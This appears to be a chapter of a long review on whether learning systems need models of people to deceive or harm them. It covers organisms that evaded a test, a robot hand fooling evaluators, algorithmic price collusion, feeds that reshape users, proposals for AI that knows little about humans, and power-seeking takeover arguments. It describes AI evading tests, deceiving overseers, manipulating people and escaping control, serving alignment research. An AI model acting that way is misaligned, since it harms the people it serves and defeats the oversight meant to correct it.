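*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes digital organisms that "played dead", a case that comes closer to fitting a social description. Charles Ofria of Michigan State University was studying small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional mutations. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study something else, so he tried to block every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the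 mutant if it was faster than its parent.

Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying themselves. He then gave the test inputs the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to perform the speed-up tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of passing the test, and it could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

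In the early version, the organisms' behaviour depended on inputs that distinguished the test from ordinary life. An observer might describe that information with a social concept, "being watched", but a program can use it just by checking its inputs against a few fixed numbers and stopping if they match. The same program would work equally well if those numbers marked a patch of bad weather. In the later version, the inputs no longer distinguished the test from ordinary life, so the organisms got past it without any information that they were being tested.

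Lehman and colleagues also describe a 1997 student competition at the University of Texas in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. The network received only the board position as input, and evolution selected for winning, though a spectator might call the tactic sabotage.

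Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection, so the anecdotes show what evolutionary selection can produce but not how often it does so. The behaviour they describe was also mostly a nuisance to the experimenters.

### A hand between the camera and the ball

OpenAI had suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. The following year its researchers, working with DeepMind, published a way to train agents from such feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which they preferred. They trained a neural network to predict the answers, then used its predictions as the reward for a policy. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the predicted rewards added up over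 each clip, the network's probability that a person prefers the first is

e^*r*₁ / (e^*r*₁ + e^*r*₂)

If one clip's total is 1 higher than the other's, the model predicts that a person will prefer it 73% of the time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips this way, without anyone having to define a backflip. It needed about 900 comparisons between clips, which took less than an hour of human time.

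OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the robot hand that fooled its evaluators, which was also trained with this method. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers solved this by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

This meets the definition of functional deception: evaluators got a false impression, and the policy got more reward. A learner with only two actions shows how little is needed to produce it. Suppose that the hand can either grasp the ball or hover in front of it, and that evaluators approve a real grasp 20% of the time, because grasping is difficult and most attempts look clumsy, and a hover 70% of the time. (These figures are invented.) The learner stores one number for each action, its preference for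 that action. Let *d* be the preference for hovering minus the preference for grasping. The learner hovers with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*))

so it starts at even odds when *d* = 0.

After each trial, the learner receives a reward *R* of 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval. Under the standard *gradient bandit* rule, with step size *a*, the preference for the chosen action rises by *aR* times the probability of the other action, and the other preference falls by the same amount. When the two actions are equally likely, each approved trial moves the gap *d* by *a* in favour of the action taken. The learner hovers half the time and wins approval on 70% of those trials, which moves the gap towards hovering by an average of 0.35*a* per trial. It grasps the other half of the time and wins approval on 20% of those trials, which moves the gap towards grasping by an average of 0.10*a*. The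 net average movement is 0.25*a* towards hovering.

At other odds, the average movement is 2*a* × *p*(1 − *p*) × (0.7 − 0.2), which simplifies to *a* × *p*(1 − *p*). This is positive whenever the learner still tries both actions. With a step size of 0.1, the average movement raises hovering from 50% of trials to 90% after roughly 130 trials, and to 99% after about 1,100.

No term in the update represents a person or a camera. Hovering has a higher approval rate because of the camera's position, but the learner never receives that explanation. If someone draws depth lines and approval for hovering drops to 5%, the average movement changes sign, and the learner gradually returns to grasping. An onlooker might think it had realised that it could no longer fool the evaluators. But if training had stopped before the lines were drawn, the learner would keep hovering.

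The real hand had to find a useful movement among a vast number of possible ones, and its policy was a neural network with far more than two numbers. A defender of the strict claim could also point out that the real system, unlike the toy example, contained a human model, namely the network that predicted people's preferences. But that network only had to give high scores to scenes that looked like a grasp. It did not need to distinguish what the evaluator believed from what was true, and the hand exploited the cases where the two differed. The two-action learner shows that the trick can arise without a predictor, as long as the learner receives approval directly.

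Christiano and colleagues found a related problem in the video game Pong when they trained the predictor only on comparisons from the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. Continued feedback would catch many loopholes, but the hand was fooling its evaluators. More of the same feedback would have reinforced the hovering until somebody changed what the evaluators saw.

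### Sellers that keep prices high

Pricing is where a very simple learner could most plausibly do real damage. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two firms that sell similar products and repeatedly set prices simultaneously. Each firm used *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning that fills in a table of estimated values. The programs could not communicate with each other, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

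Each firm's profit can be calculated from the demand formula and costs in the main experiment. If both firms charge the competitive price of about 1.47, each earns 0.22 per period. If both charge the monopoly price of about 1.93, each earns 0.34. But if one firm then cuts its price to 1.66, it earns 0.41 for that period and its rival earns 0.20. The temptation to undercut normally drives prices down, and human cartels resist it by threatening to retaliate.

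Each program could choose among 15 prices, and it remembered only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 cells in the table, one for every price in every situation. After charging price *p* in situation *s* and arriving in situation *s′*, the program updates one cell:

new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − α) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α × [profit + δ × highest *Q* in *s′*]

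The learning rate α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and the discount factor δ sets how much future profit counts. The main experiment used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. At first the programs chose prices at random, but over time they more often chose the price with the highest value in the table.

The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues measured the extra profit on a scale from 0% for competition to 100% for a perfect cartel. Across the learning settings they tried, the average ranged from 70% to 90%. It was 85% in the main experiment, 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the programs' memory of past prices or made the programs heavily discount the future.

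To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The rival cut its own price in response, and most of these price wars ended within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. The researchers interpreted this as a learned scheme of punishment and forgiveness. When the forced cut was small, both programs then cut their prices even further, which the researchers thought a mechanical return to a stable price level could hardly explain.

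This interpretation matters in economics because collusion counts as *genuine* if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains the high prices, but as *spurious* if the algorithms merely fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable (*Learning to Charge More*, 2025). An earlier replication in *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) suggested that the programs might simply return to their usual price after a shock.

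In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs, froze their tables and then forced price changes. They did find high prices, about 1.78 on average, a fifth above the competitive level, and rivals did respond to a forced price cut by cutting their own prices. But when the researchers forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a cartel partner should welcome, the rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it did after an undercut.

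They traced this to the structure of the tables. Once the tables are frozen, each situation leads to only one next situation, so the pair must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same pattern, so prices returned to it after any disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their starting prices, but more slowly and in 70% of trials, compared with 99% for trained pairs.

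Next they gave each program an opponent that would keep prices high until somebody undercut it, then compete forever. A program that could account for threats should not undercut such an opponent, but 77% did so within four periods and never got the high prices back. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote punishment rules by hand that fitted into the table, so its size does not explain the result. They also confirmed that a single forced price cut usually loses money. But a program that planned its whole sequence of prices against its partner's frozen table would have earned 17.5% more on average. The programs kept prices high because they had stopped trying the alternatives, not because the alternatives were unprofitable.

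(The gap fell to 10.4% in five pairs trained until their behaviour was stable, as in the original study, so longer training removes some of the missed opportunity.)

The dispute about punishment hardly matters for the strict claim. Even if the tables contain a rule for retaliation, that rule only connects two past prices to a new one, without any idea of a competitor who might be frightened by it. With or without such a rule, the programs harm customers by charging too much and return to overcharging after a disturbance, although they have nowhere to store a belief about a mind. This is a counterexample to the strict claim within the simulation, but it remains uncertain whether the same thing happens outside one.

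### Petrol stations and trading floors

The best-known field study comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so they used variation in adoption that came from decisions at brands' headquarters. Margins rose after adoption, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted.

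In the working-paper version, Assad and colleagues put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. One would expect this pattern if the software weakens competition. If it only predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should also have gained, as should the only adopter in a two-station market. But the study's data covered prices and margins, not the software's workings, so it cannot show whether the programs learned by trial and error or what they represented.

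Evidence from Sweden is less alarming. In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg studied the Swedish petrol market from 2021 to 2023, using detailed data on which station used which algorithm. Only a handful of stations used AI. They changed prices much more often than the others, and their margins were somewhat lower on average.

Speed is another reason for doubt. The German margins rose over a couple of years, but the simulated programs took about 850,000 periods to settle in a typical experiment. German stations change prices about once an hour, so that would be 97 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tried a more modern method that uses neural networks, allows any price in a range and applies what it learns about one price to similar prices. Some pairs settled on high prices within about 50,000 periods, or roughly six years, which is still slower than the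 German rise. In 36% of simulations, undercutting for one period was unprofitable. The programs of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso usually passed the same test, but it covers only one period, so a longer plan of undercutting might still be profitable.

Q-learning is too slow to be practical in a live market, but firms could train their algorithms in advance. For the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), researchers therefore trained the algorithm against copies of itself and then fixed its strategy. But a strategy learned with one partner may fail with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs that had not trained together, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then mostly recovered in under a tenth of the original learning time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that re-pairing programs with learning switched off removed 80% of the price increase.

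It is also unclear how many firms use programs of this kind. The San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026) reports that AI pricing has grown rapidly and spread across many sectors, but it counts systems that analyse large data sets to predict supply and demand, which need not learn by trial and error. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in real pricing. It also cites work in which programs did not collude if they kept trying random prices often enough.

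Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated financial traders that have private information about an asset and use reinforcement learning to learn how to trade on it. Without any agreement or communication, the traders kept their profits above the competitive level by reacting too weakly to what they knew. The paper identifies two mechanisms. When there is little random trading and many investors ignore information, the traders learn strategies in which a suspicious price movement triggers aggressive trading. Under other conditions, the learning procedure is biased and discards profitable strategies too early.

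The biased kind of collusion does not depend on threats, and according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) it persists even in efficient markets. The survey also explains why it matters if many traders use similar software. Foolish traders can still produce sensible prices if their mistakes are independent and cancel out, but they may not if they all make the same mistakes.

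In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues had themselves ruled out any agreement or intent. This is a reasonable point about English, and it repeats the argument about whether fireflies deceive, but it doesn't affect whether the other investors lose money.

### Feeds that change what people want

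A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products to show each user, and its designers often reward it for clicks. It can get more clicks by finding things that people already like, or by changing people so that they click more. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical traffic system that has to satisfy its users. It could get a high reward by giving good directions or by nudging people towards destinations that are easier to reach. Stuart Russell similarly argued in *Human Compatible* that a social media system that maximises clicks does better if its users become more predictable.

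Suppose a feed can show calm posts or angry ones. A user clicks on half of the calm posts, however many they see. At first they click on only 40% of the angry ones, but each angry post they see raises that figure by one percentage point, up to a maximum of 80%. A system rewarded only for the next click will show calm posts. Over 100 posts, though, the calm feed earns 50 clicks on average and the angry feed about 72, so a system rewarded for total clicks will do better with the angry feed.

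The two-number learner that trained the robot hand could discover this by giving each new user one feed or the other and counting the clicks at the end. It would not need any information about anger or taste, or the concept of changing somebody's mind. It would record only the extra clicks that result from the change in the user. Rewarding only the next click would remove this incentive, but a feed can also change people by accident. If users clicked on 55% of angry posts from the beginning, a system rewarded only for the next click would show them those posts and have the same effect on them.

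This evidence is weaker than the pricing experiments because it shows that a feed can have an incentive to change users' preferences, but not that a real feed has done so. People's tastes change for many reasons, and a system that follows a change can look much like one that causes it. A platform could distinguish the two by randomly assigning users to systems with short-term or long-term rewards, then comparing what those users choose when neither system is selecting for them. Facebook's decision to stop maximising clicks doesn't show that its feed changed preferences, because a feed can have bad results without doing that.

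### Where trial and error stops working

The learners found all these strategies through a great many attempts, each followed by feedback. A failed attempt only lowered a number. The two-action learner needed over a hundred trials to choose between two predefined movements, and the sellers needed hundreds of thousands of periods to fill in a small table. Adding options makes the search harder. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without extending the training, the average price increase fell by nearly two-thirds.

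The systems also relied on social arrangements that others had built. The evaluators decided what counted as a grasp and where to put the camera. Customers' demand and the rival's table determined which prices were profitable. A strategy could fit such an arrangement closely without representing it, but it worked only while the arrangement stayed the same. Adding depth lines made hovering useless, and pairing a seller with a new rival made its table almost useless, until further trials could produce another strategy.

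Online pricing and social media feeds meet these conditions outside the laboratory. A large online shop or social network can run millions of trials a day, measure the results immediately and survive nearly all of its mistakes. Each customer loses a little and has no good way to respond, but the total loss can be large, as with the biased loan model. People may notice the harm and still fail to stop it, because competition law typically targets explicit agreements between firms, and these programs make none. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities could demand the algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market, which they could never do with human managers. If there is no punishment rule to find, as the later audit suggests, authorities would do better to watch prices directly.

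A simple optimiser is unlikely to learn by trial and error how to defeat an alert opponent who can shut it down after one detected attempt. Suppose a robot has to disable a watchful roboticist, who will switch it off for good the first time he notices it trying. If each attempt has a 70% chance of going unnoticed, the robot has less than a 3% chance of getting through ten attempts undetected (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028), and a learner of this kind needs far more than ten. Ofria was also alert, but his organisms got past his second test because they had many generations to adapt before he changed it again. They lost once he monitored them continuously.

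A system could instead practise on a simulated roboticist, as the sellers practised on each other, and then act once in the real world. But this would help only if the simulated roboticist reacted much as the real one would, so the simulator would have to contain a good model of a person. The system might also learn from fewer attempts. Frick's programs learned many times faster than the older ones, largely because they treated similar prices as having similar effects, which is true of markets. The corresponding facts about an alert opponent would include what that person has noticed, what they suspect and what they are likely to do next.

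## Proposals to build AI that knows little about people, 2019 to 2021

If a machine must know what an alert opponent has noticed and suspects before it can defeat them, one way to make it safer is to stop it from learning such things. Between 2019 and 2021, several researchers considered building advanced AI that would be very good at physics, engineering or mathematics but have little or no model of humans. Their case assumed only that the worst outcomes are less likely if a machine cannot predict how people think, which is closer to the scale claim than to the strict claim. Critics mostly accepted this assumption but questioned whether such a machine would be useful and how long it would continue to know little about people.

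### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already described a design of this kind on Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI safety. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* defines such a genie as an AI that its designers have kept from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. A "genie", in Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command. "Behaviorist" refers to B. F. Skinner and other psychologists who avoided discussing what happens inside the mind. The genie could still have crude expectations about people, such as that a night guard comes past at ten, but not a theory of what would make him suspicious.

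Arbital lists several dangers that the restriction might reduce at once. The AI would be less able to manipulate its programmers or improve itself. It would also be less likely to model people in so much detail that the models could suffer, or to model distant superintelligences that might influence it.

Yudkowsky sketched two ways to build such an AI. One is a system that can rewrite itself but detects when work on a problem is about to involve modelling a mind, and then switches to the approved models. It would need a reliable test that covers anything people have partly affected, which on Earth includes the price of steel and the position of every parked car. The other is a system with fixed algorithms that its designers fully understand, where human monitors approve each new subject and never approve psychology. The monitors would have to be constantly vigilant, especially if they had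 to check a new model of people that the system proposed every second.

Paul Christiano, the computer scientist who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, left a sceptical comment on the page. He thought it would be shocking if people gave up so much capability for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was more or less under control until it started thinking about people. He would take such behaviour as a sign of a deeper fault that would cause trouble in another way. Omohundro's chess robot has such a fault, since it would protect the plug even if it knew nothing about the roboticist's psychology.

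### Audits and what people approve of

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wanted researchers to put more effort into designs that learn nothing about human values. Most safety research that year went in the opposite direction. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, for example, describes a scheme for learning human values by asking people questions, and warns that different ways of asking will interact with people's biases.

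Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an advanced AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first test it on invented cities, then on stranger ones, and each time it produces a sensible-looking design with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust these results more if the AI had no model of humans. An AI that has learned what people approve of will produce designs that are partly good and partly suited to winning approval, and the developers can judge the designs only by whether they approve of them.

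They express this in terms of *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities *X* and *Y* it is

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*)P(*y*))]

where the sum runs over every pair of values. It is zero if the two are independent. The more information a system's designs share with the auditors' judgement, Kumar and Garrabrant argue, the less independent the audit is.

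Some invented figures illustrate the effect. Suppose that half of the AI's designs are good and that auditors pass 90% of the good ones. If the AI knows only about transport, its mistakes are fairly easy to see, and the auditors pass 10% of the flawed designs. A design that passes is then good 90% of the time (0.45/0.50). If the AI also knows what auditors like, its flawed designs look much better, and the auditors pass 80% of them. A design that passes is then good only 53% of the time (0.45/0.85), compared with 50% before the audit. The mutual information between the verdict and the design's quality falls from 0.53 bits to 0.014 bits.

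This argument also applies to some systems without social concepts. Kumar and Garrabrant count any accurate predictor of human approval as a human model, even one that only outputs yes or no for descriptions of outcomes. Such a predictor, like the one that trained the hovering robot hand, need not represent what anyone believes. Developers would have to keep the auditors' approval out of training to keep an audit independent, regardless of what the system knows about minds.

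Even that would not make it fully independent, as Kumar and Garrabrant point out. Developers who find a flaw will reject the system, change it and try again until a version passes. Suppose only one version in 100 is good and the auditors have the same low error rates as before. Out of 1,000 versions, they would pass 9 good ones and 99 flawed ones, so the version they accepted would be flawed 92% of the time. The people debugging the system would have selected for flaws they could not see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than the pressure inside training, which acts far more often.

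### Bugs, manipulation and unexpected agents

Developers with a sound theory of safe AI might also make programming errors. Kumar and Garrabrant want all the systems near the intended design to be safe, in case the developers build one of those by accident. If a programmer got a plus or minus sign wrong in the objective, a system meant to solve puzzles would do badly at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences would work towards whatever people most want to avoid. Even if an AI correctly cares about people's values, an outsider could extract concessions from it by threatening the things it values.

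They make a similar argument about manipulation, that a system with a good model of people is close in design to one that manipulates them. A good psychological model can predict which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond to a given action. An assistant that already predicts whether a reader will agree with each possible reply needs only a small change to start choosing the replies that the reader will agree with. If it had no such predictor, somebody would have to build one or the assistant would have to learn one.

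Models of people might also contain *unexpected agents*. To predict what a person with a goal will do, a system may have to search for the plan that best serves that goal. Training might turn this search into something that pursues ends of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models raise this risk only slightly.

They conclude that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, whatever the overall chance of catastrophe from bugs, because those outcomes depend on information about people. This is convincing when a bug reverses the system's objective, but less so for human extinction. A system could cause extinction just by taking the resources people need to survive, although it might need a human model to overcome their resistance.

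### Tasks that leak information about people

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged several difficulties. It is hard even to specify the task of designing a transit system without describing how far people will walk and when they travel. Abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. Written objectives usually leave out things that people care about, and the usual remedy is to have the machine infer what its users meant, which requires a model of humans. Developers may also want an AI to copy certain human abilities, which might be hard to separate from human preferences.

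Kumar and Garrabrant say that even if these obstacles could be overcome and an AI could prove any theorem or arrange atoms precisely, it is not obvious how its owners would use it to bring about a good future.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, responded with a more abstract version of the usefulness problem. People want very few of the things a capable AI could do, and each yes-or-no fact about their wishes halves the possibilities, so it takes 20 such facts to pick out one behaviour from about a million. Shah argued that a system with enough of these facts to be really useful would understand people very well, whether or not anyone called that a human model. Without them, he argued, the system could improve only up to a point in many kinds of work.

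### Science without psychology

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at MIRI, turned the idea into a training plan called *STEM AI*. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal activity to make sure that it was not representing anything outside these fields. Hubinger expected such a model to be much less able to trick people than one with a detailed understanding of human behaviour.

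Hubinger did not think that ignorance of people would be enough to make the system safe. He expected a model that did the training task as well as possible to have instrumental goals that conflict with human interests, as Bostrom's thesis predicts. The inspections are supposed to keep developers from producing such a model, but a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still create another that thinks about forbidden ones. He therefore wanted developers to go further, either by preventing the model from doing any internal search for ways to reach a goal, or by ensuring that it never chose outputs for their later consequences. He hoped that both would be easier if the system did not model humans, because modelling an agent may make a system more likely to become one.

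*Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* reports Soares's more pessimistic view that training an AI to do research that significantly advances science would, by default, give it dangerous instrumental goals. If he is right, a physics curriculum would not prevent these goals, though it might still delay the system from learning enough to act on them.

By 2020, some strong AI systems had learned nothing about people. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and random moves. Its neural network estimates the likely result from a position and how promising each move is. A search uses these estimates to look ahead, and training adjusts the network to better predict the search's choices and the results of the games. AlphaZero is goal-directed, since it finds a new way to win when its opponent does something unusual. It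 also predicts its opponent's replies, but because both players can see the whole board, it never has to distinguish what the opponent believes from what is true.

AlphaFold, also from DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of building blocks. It learned from known sequences and structures measured in laboratories, and by late 2020 many of its predictions were about as accurate as experiments. Biologists had worked on the problem for decades, so AlphaFold is a good example of valuable science done without a model of people.

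AlphaZero and AlphaFold both had tasks that were unusually easy to evaluate. The rules of chess are enough to simulate a game perfectly and determine who has won, and AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with measured protein structures. A new cancer treatment or a plan for a factory is much harder to evaluate, and a system that did such work would have to choose experiments, obtain materials and deal with delays. The examples also provide little evidence about safety. AlphaZero's moves affect only the board, and AlphaFold makes predictions without acting on them, so a thorough knowledge of psychology would hardly have made either system dangerous.

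Hubinger thought that progress on purely scientific problems might bring larger benefits, including cures for major diseases, than any other use of AI. His main worry was that STEM AI could not help make later systems safe, because its own safety came from not modelling people. It might speed up the development of other, more dangerous AI without making that AI safer. He suggested using it to develop technologies that could help with safety indirectly, such as running a copy of a human brain on a computer, but was unsure whether this would work.

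### Hiding the judge from the answerer

In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano (2021) examines a narrower use of ignorance about people, to make a system answer questions honestly. He imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions such as why Alice has just wired $1,000 into the account. Its developers train it on questions that people can reliably answer, hoping it will learn what he calls the *intended policy* of translating whatever it knows into plain language. It might instead learn the *instrumental policy* of saying whatever scores well in training, for example by predicting what a person would answer.

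Both policies give the right answers in training, but they give different answers to questions that people could not answer. If the AI bought a stock because it had inferred secret merger talks, the intended policy would report the talks, while the instrumental policy would give whatever explanation would seem plausible to someone who didn't know about them.

Christiano worried that the instrumental policy might be easier to learn than honest answering. An AI that makes money probably has to predict people already, so it can reuse that ability to predict their answers. Honest answering may require new machinery to translate the AI's own representation of the world into human language. Hiding facts about people from the AI would remove this advantage of the instrumental policy. It would not correct errors in the training answers, which also favour the instrumental policy because it can learn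 to repeat them.

He doubted that the facts would stay hidden. Buildings, tools and prices reveal something about how people reason, and the instrumental policy could exploit this information where the intended policy might not. He also described a case where hiding information would not help at all. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* models an idealised person who sees some observations, works out which states of the world could have produced them, and answers accordingly. An AI could learn this procedure from the training questions and answers alone. It could then answer by working out what the person would observe and infer, leaving out anything the observations did not show. If a camera showed a hand apparently holding a ball, the AI would report that the hand was holding the ball.

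Measuring how much a system knows about people is also harder than the formula for mutual information suggests. The formula applies to quantities that could have taken other values, but human psychology is fixed, and nobody can repeat the training in a world where people are different. Christiano considered using an adversary, a second model trained to extract facts about people from the first model's internal activity, and penalising the first model whenever the adversary succeeded. But the adversary might learn those facts from its own training instead. If developers gave it too little time or computing power to do that, the first model might be able to scramble the information so that the adversary missed it.

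Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes similar later proposals and counterexamples to them. In one counterexample, a model predicts human answers in a deliberately obscured form.

Christiano's broader objection was that this amounts to "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by hoping that attackers never learn how it works. Cryptographers prefer methods that remain secure even when everything except a secret key is public. An AI that is safe only while it lacks certain facts becomes less safe as it gets better at inferring them. Christiano preferred approaches that would work even if the AI had a good model of people and of its own training, and he would return to hiding information only if those approaches failed.

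### Garrabrant and Shah

In February 2021, Garrabrant discussed human models at length with Shah, who by then worked at DeepMind. Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had changed since 2019. He still thought that a system that models people might start manipulating them, but he was now more concerned that nobody would be able to tell if it did.

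Garrabrant preferred to rule out all thinking about people in an AI, because he saw no hope of distinguishing manipulation from legitimate thinking about people. For example, an AI that writes reports for its supervisors has to predict what they already know and how they will read each sentence. It would make the same predictions to mislead them as to write clearly, so a researcher who found those predictions inside it would learn little about its intentions. In an AI that designs bridges, any such prediction would be unexpected. Garrabrant thought that with perhaps 20 years of serious effort, researchers might learn to distinguish very advanced thinking about physics from thinking about people.

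His proposed boundary is hard to check, because developers would have to establish that a system contains no human model, and a probe that doesn't find one is weak evidence that none exists. They could at least treat any human model they did find as a warning, which they could not do with the report writer.

Shah agreed that human modelling makes oversight harder, but was more optimistic about oversight in general. (In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he had very roughly estimated a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about it.) He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, not on where its feedback comes from. His example was iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI to imitate a person who has AI assistants, then use the improved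 AI as the next assistant, and repeat the process. Shah thought developers could use this method to build an AI that was excellent at physics but knew little about people, whereas a system for sales or marketing would need to know a lot about them however developers trained it.

Garrabrant replied that even in physics, the method has people oversee the system's reasoning, which exposes it to much of what is distinctive about them. Shah agreed but made the point more precise. If people judge only results, such as whether a prediction matches an experiment, their feedback can be almost independent of human psychology. If they also judge how the system reached its results, their feedback will reveal what they find clear, careful or suspicious. Using figures he said he had made up, he guessed that judging the reasoning might multiply the information about people by ten in a physics system but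 add only 1% in a marketing system.

In his summary, Shah says the main argument against avoiding human models is that a system that learns nothing about its supervisors cannot learn from their judgement of its reasoning. It would have to discover how to reason through something more like evolution, and might end up with methods that nobody understands. Garrabrant acknowledged this risk. He thought that researchers should work on both this and the risk of manipulation, because the two differ in kind, and that they had neglected manipulation.

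They also discussed how long the protection would last. Shah thought that a STEM system somewhat more capable than people would be relatively safe, because without a model of people it could not successfully behave well until the right moment and then turn on them. He was much more afraid of a far more capable system. If it had goals, it would probably seek resources, which would give it a reason to study the world, including people, and it might learn about them very quickly. This is consistent with the scale claim, since the system would acquire a human model before it acted. But it means that if the system had no such model when developers first tested it, they could not rely on that remaining true.

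Garrabrant intended AI that knows little about people as a temporary measure. He hoped it might produce a technology, such as brain scanning, that would help people solve the remaining problems by safer means. Shah thought that plans based on overseeing AI were over a hundred times more likely to work than this approach, but he favoured steering AI towards tasks like physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

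An audience member asked whether an AI that knew nothing about humans but understood agents in general might attack whoever was running it, without knowing what kind of creature that was. Shah agreed that a ban on dangerous knowledge should probably also cover agency. Garrabrant was unsure whether a powerful reasoner could do without knowledge of agency, and said that if not, many plans of this kind would fail. A ban only on knowledge of human psychology would still allow a general concept of opponents and what they can observe, which is itself a social concept.

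### The shift to human text

Shah had expected an AI to learn general reasoning from people much more easily than it could discover it from scratch. Developers have since relied on learning from people, and the leading systems start by learning to predict enormous amounts of human text. A model predicts a quarrel, a sales pitch or a detective story better if it has information about what the characters want and believe, so this training rewards the knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant hoped to keep out. Developers then usually train the model further on people's judgements of its answers.

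This supports the objection that systems without models of people would struggle to compete. Whether they would have been safer or more dangerous is untested, because nobody has built a general-purpose system of this kind and compared it with a language model. Since 2025, researchers have removed text about misbehaving AI from training data in some experiments, but the resulting models still learn about people from the rest of the text.

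## What a large-scale plan against people would have to represent, 2019 to 2026

When people notice a machine doing harm, they can switch it off, retrain it or change the passwords. A system that pursues a goal against their wishes has to get past these responses. The best argument for the scale claim is that it could not do so for long without predicting them. Researchers first tried to specify what it would have to predict by listing the conditions for a takeover or a successful deception. In 2025 a group at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned.

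### Strategic awareness

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines an argument that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He first put the probability of that happening at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in a 2022 update.

The argument concerns only systems with three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that give real power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. It engages in *agentic planning* if it makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a *world model* that predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. It has *strategic awareness* if its world model represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining power over people.

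As a rough test of strategic awareness, Carlsmith asks whether the system could work out, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The system must also use this knowledge when it plans. A language model that could write a good essay about coups would not qualify if that knowledge never affected its plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, would not qualify either, because it plans with a model that covers only the Go board.

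He includes strategic awareness because instrumental convergence depends on it. Power is useful for many goals, but this affects a plan only if the planner can recognise it. AlphaGo might win more games on a larger computer, but it will never try to obtain one, because nothing in its model corresponds to a computer.

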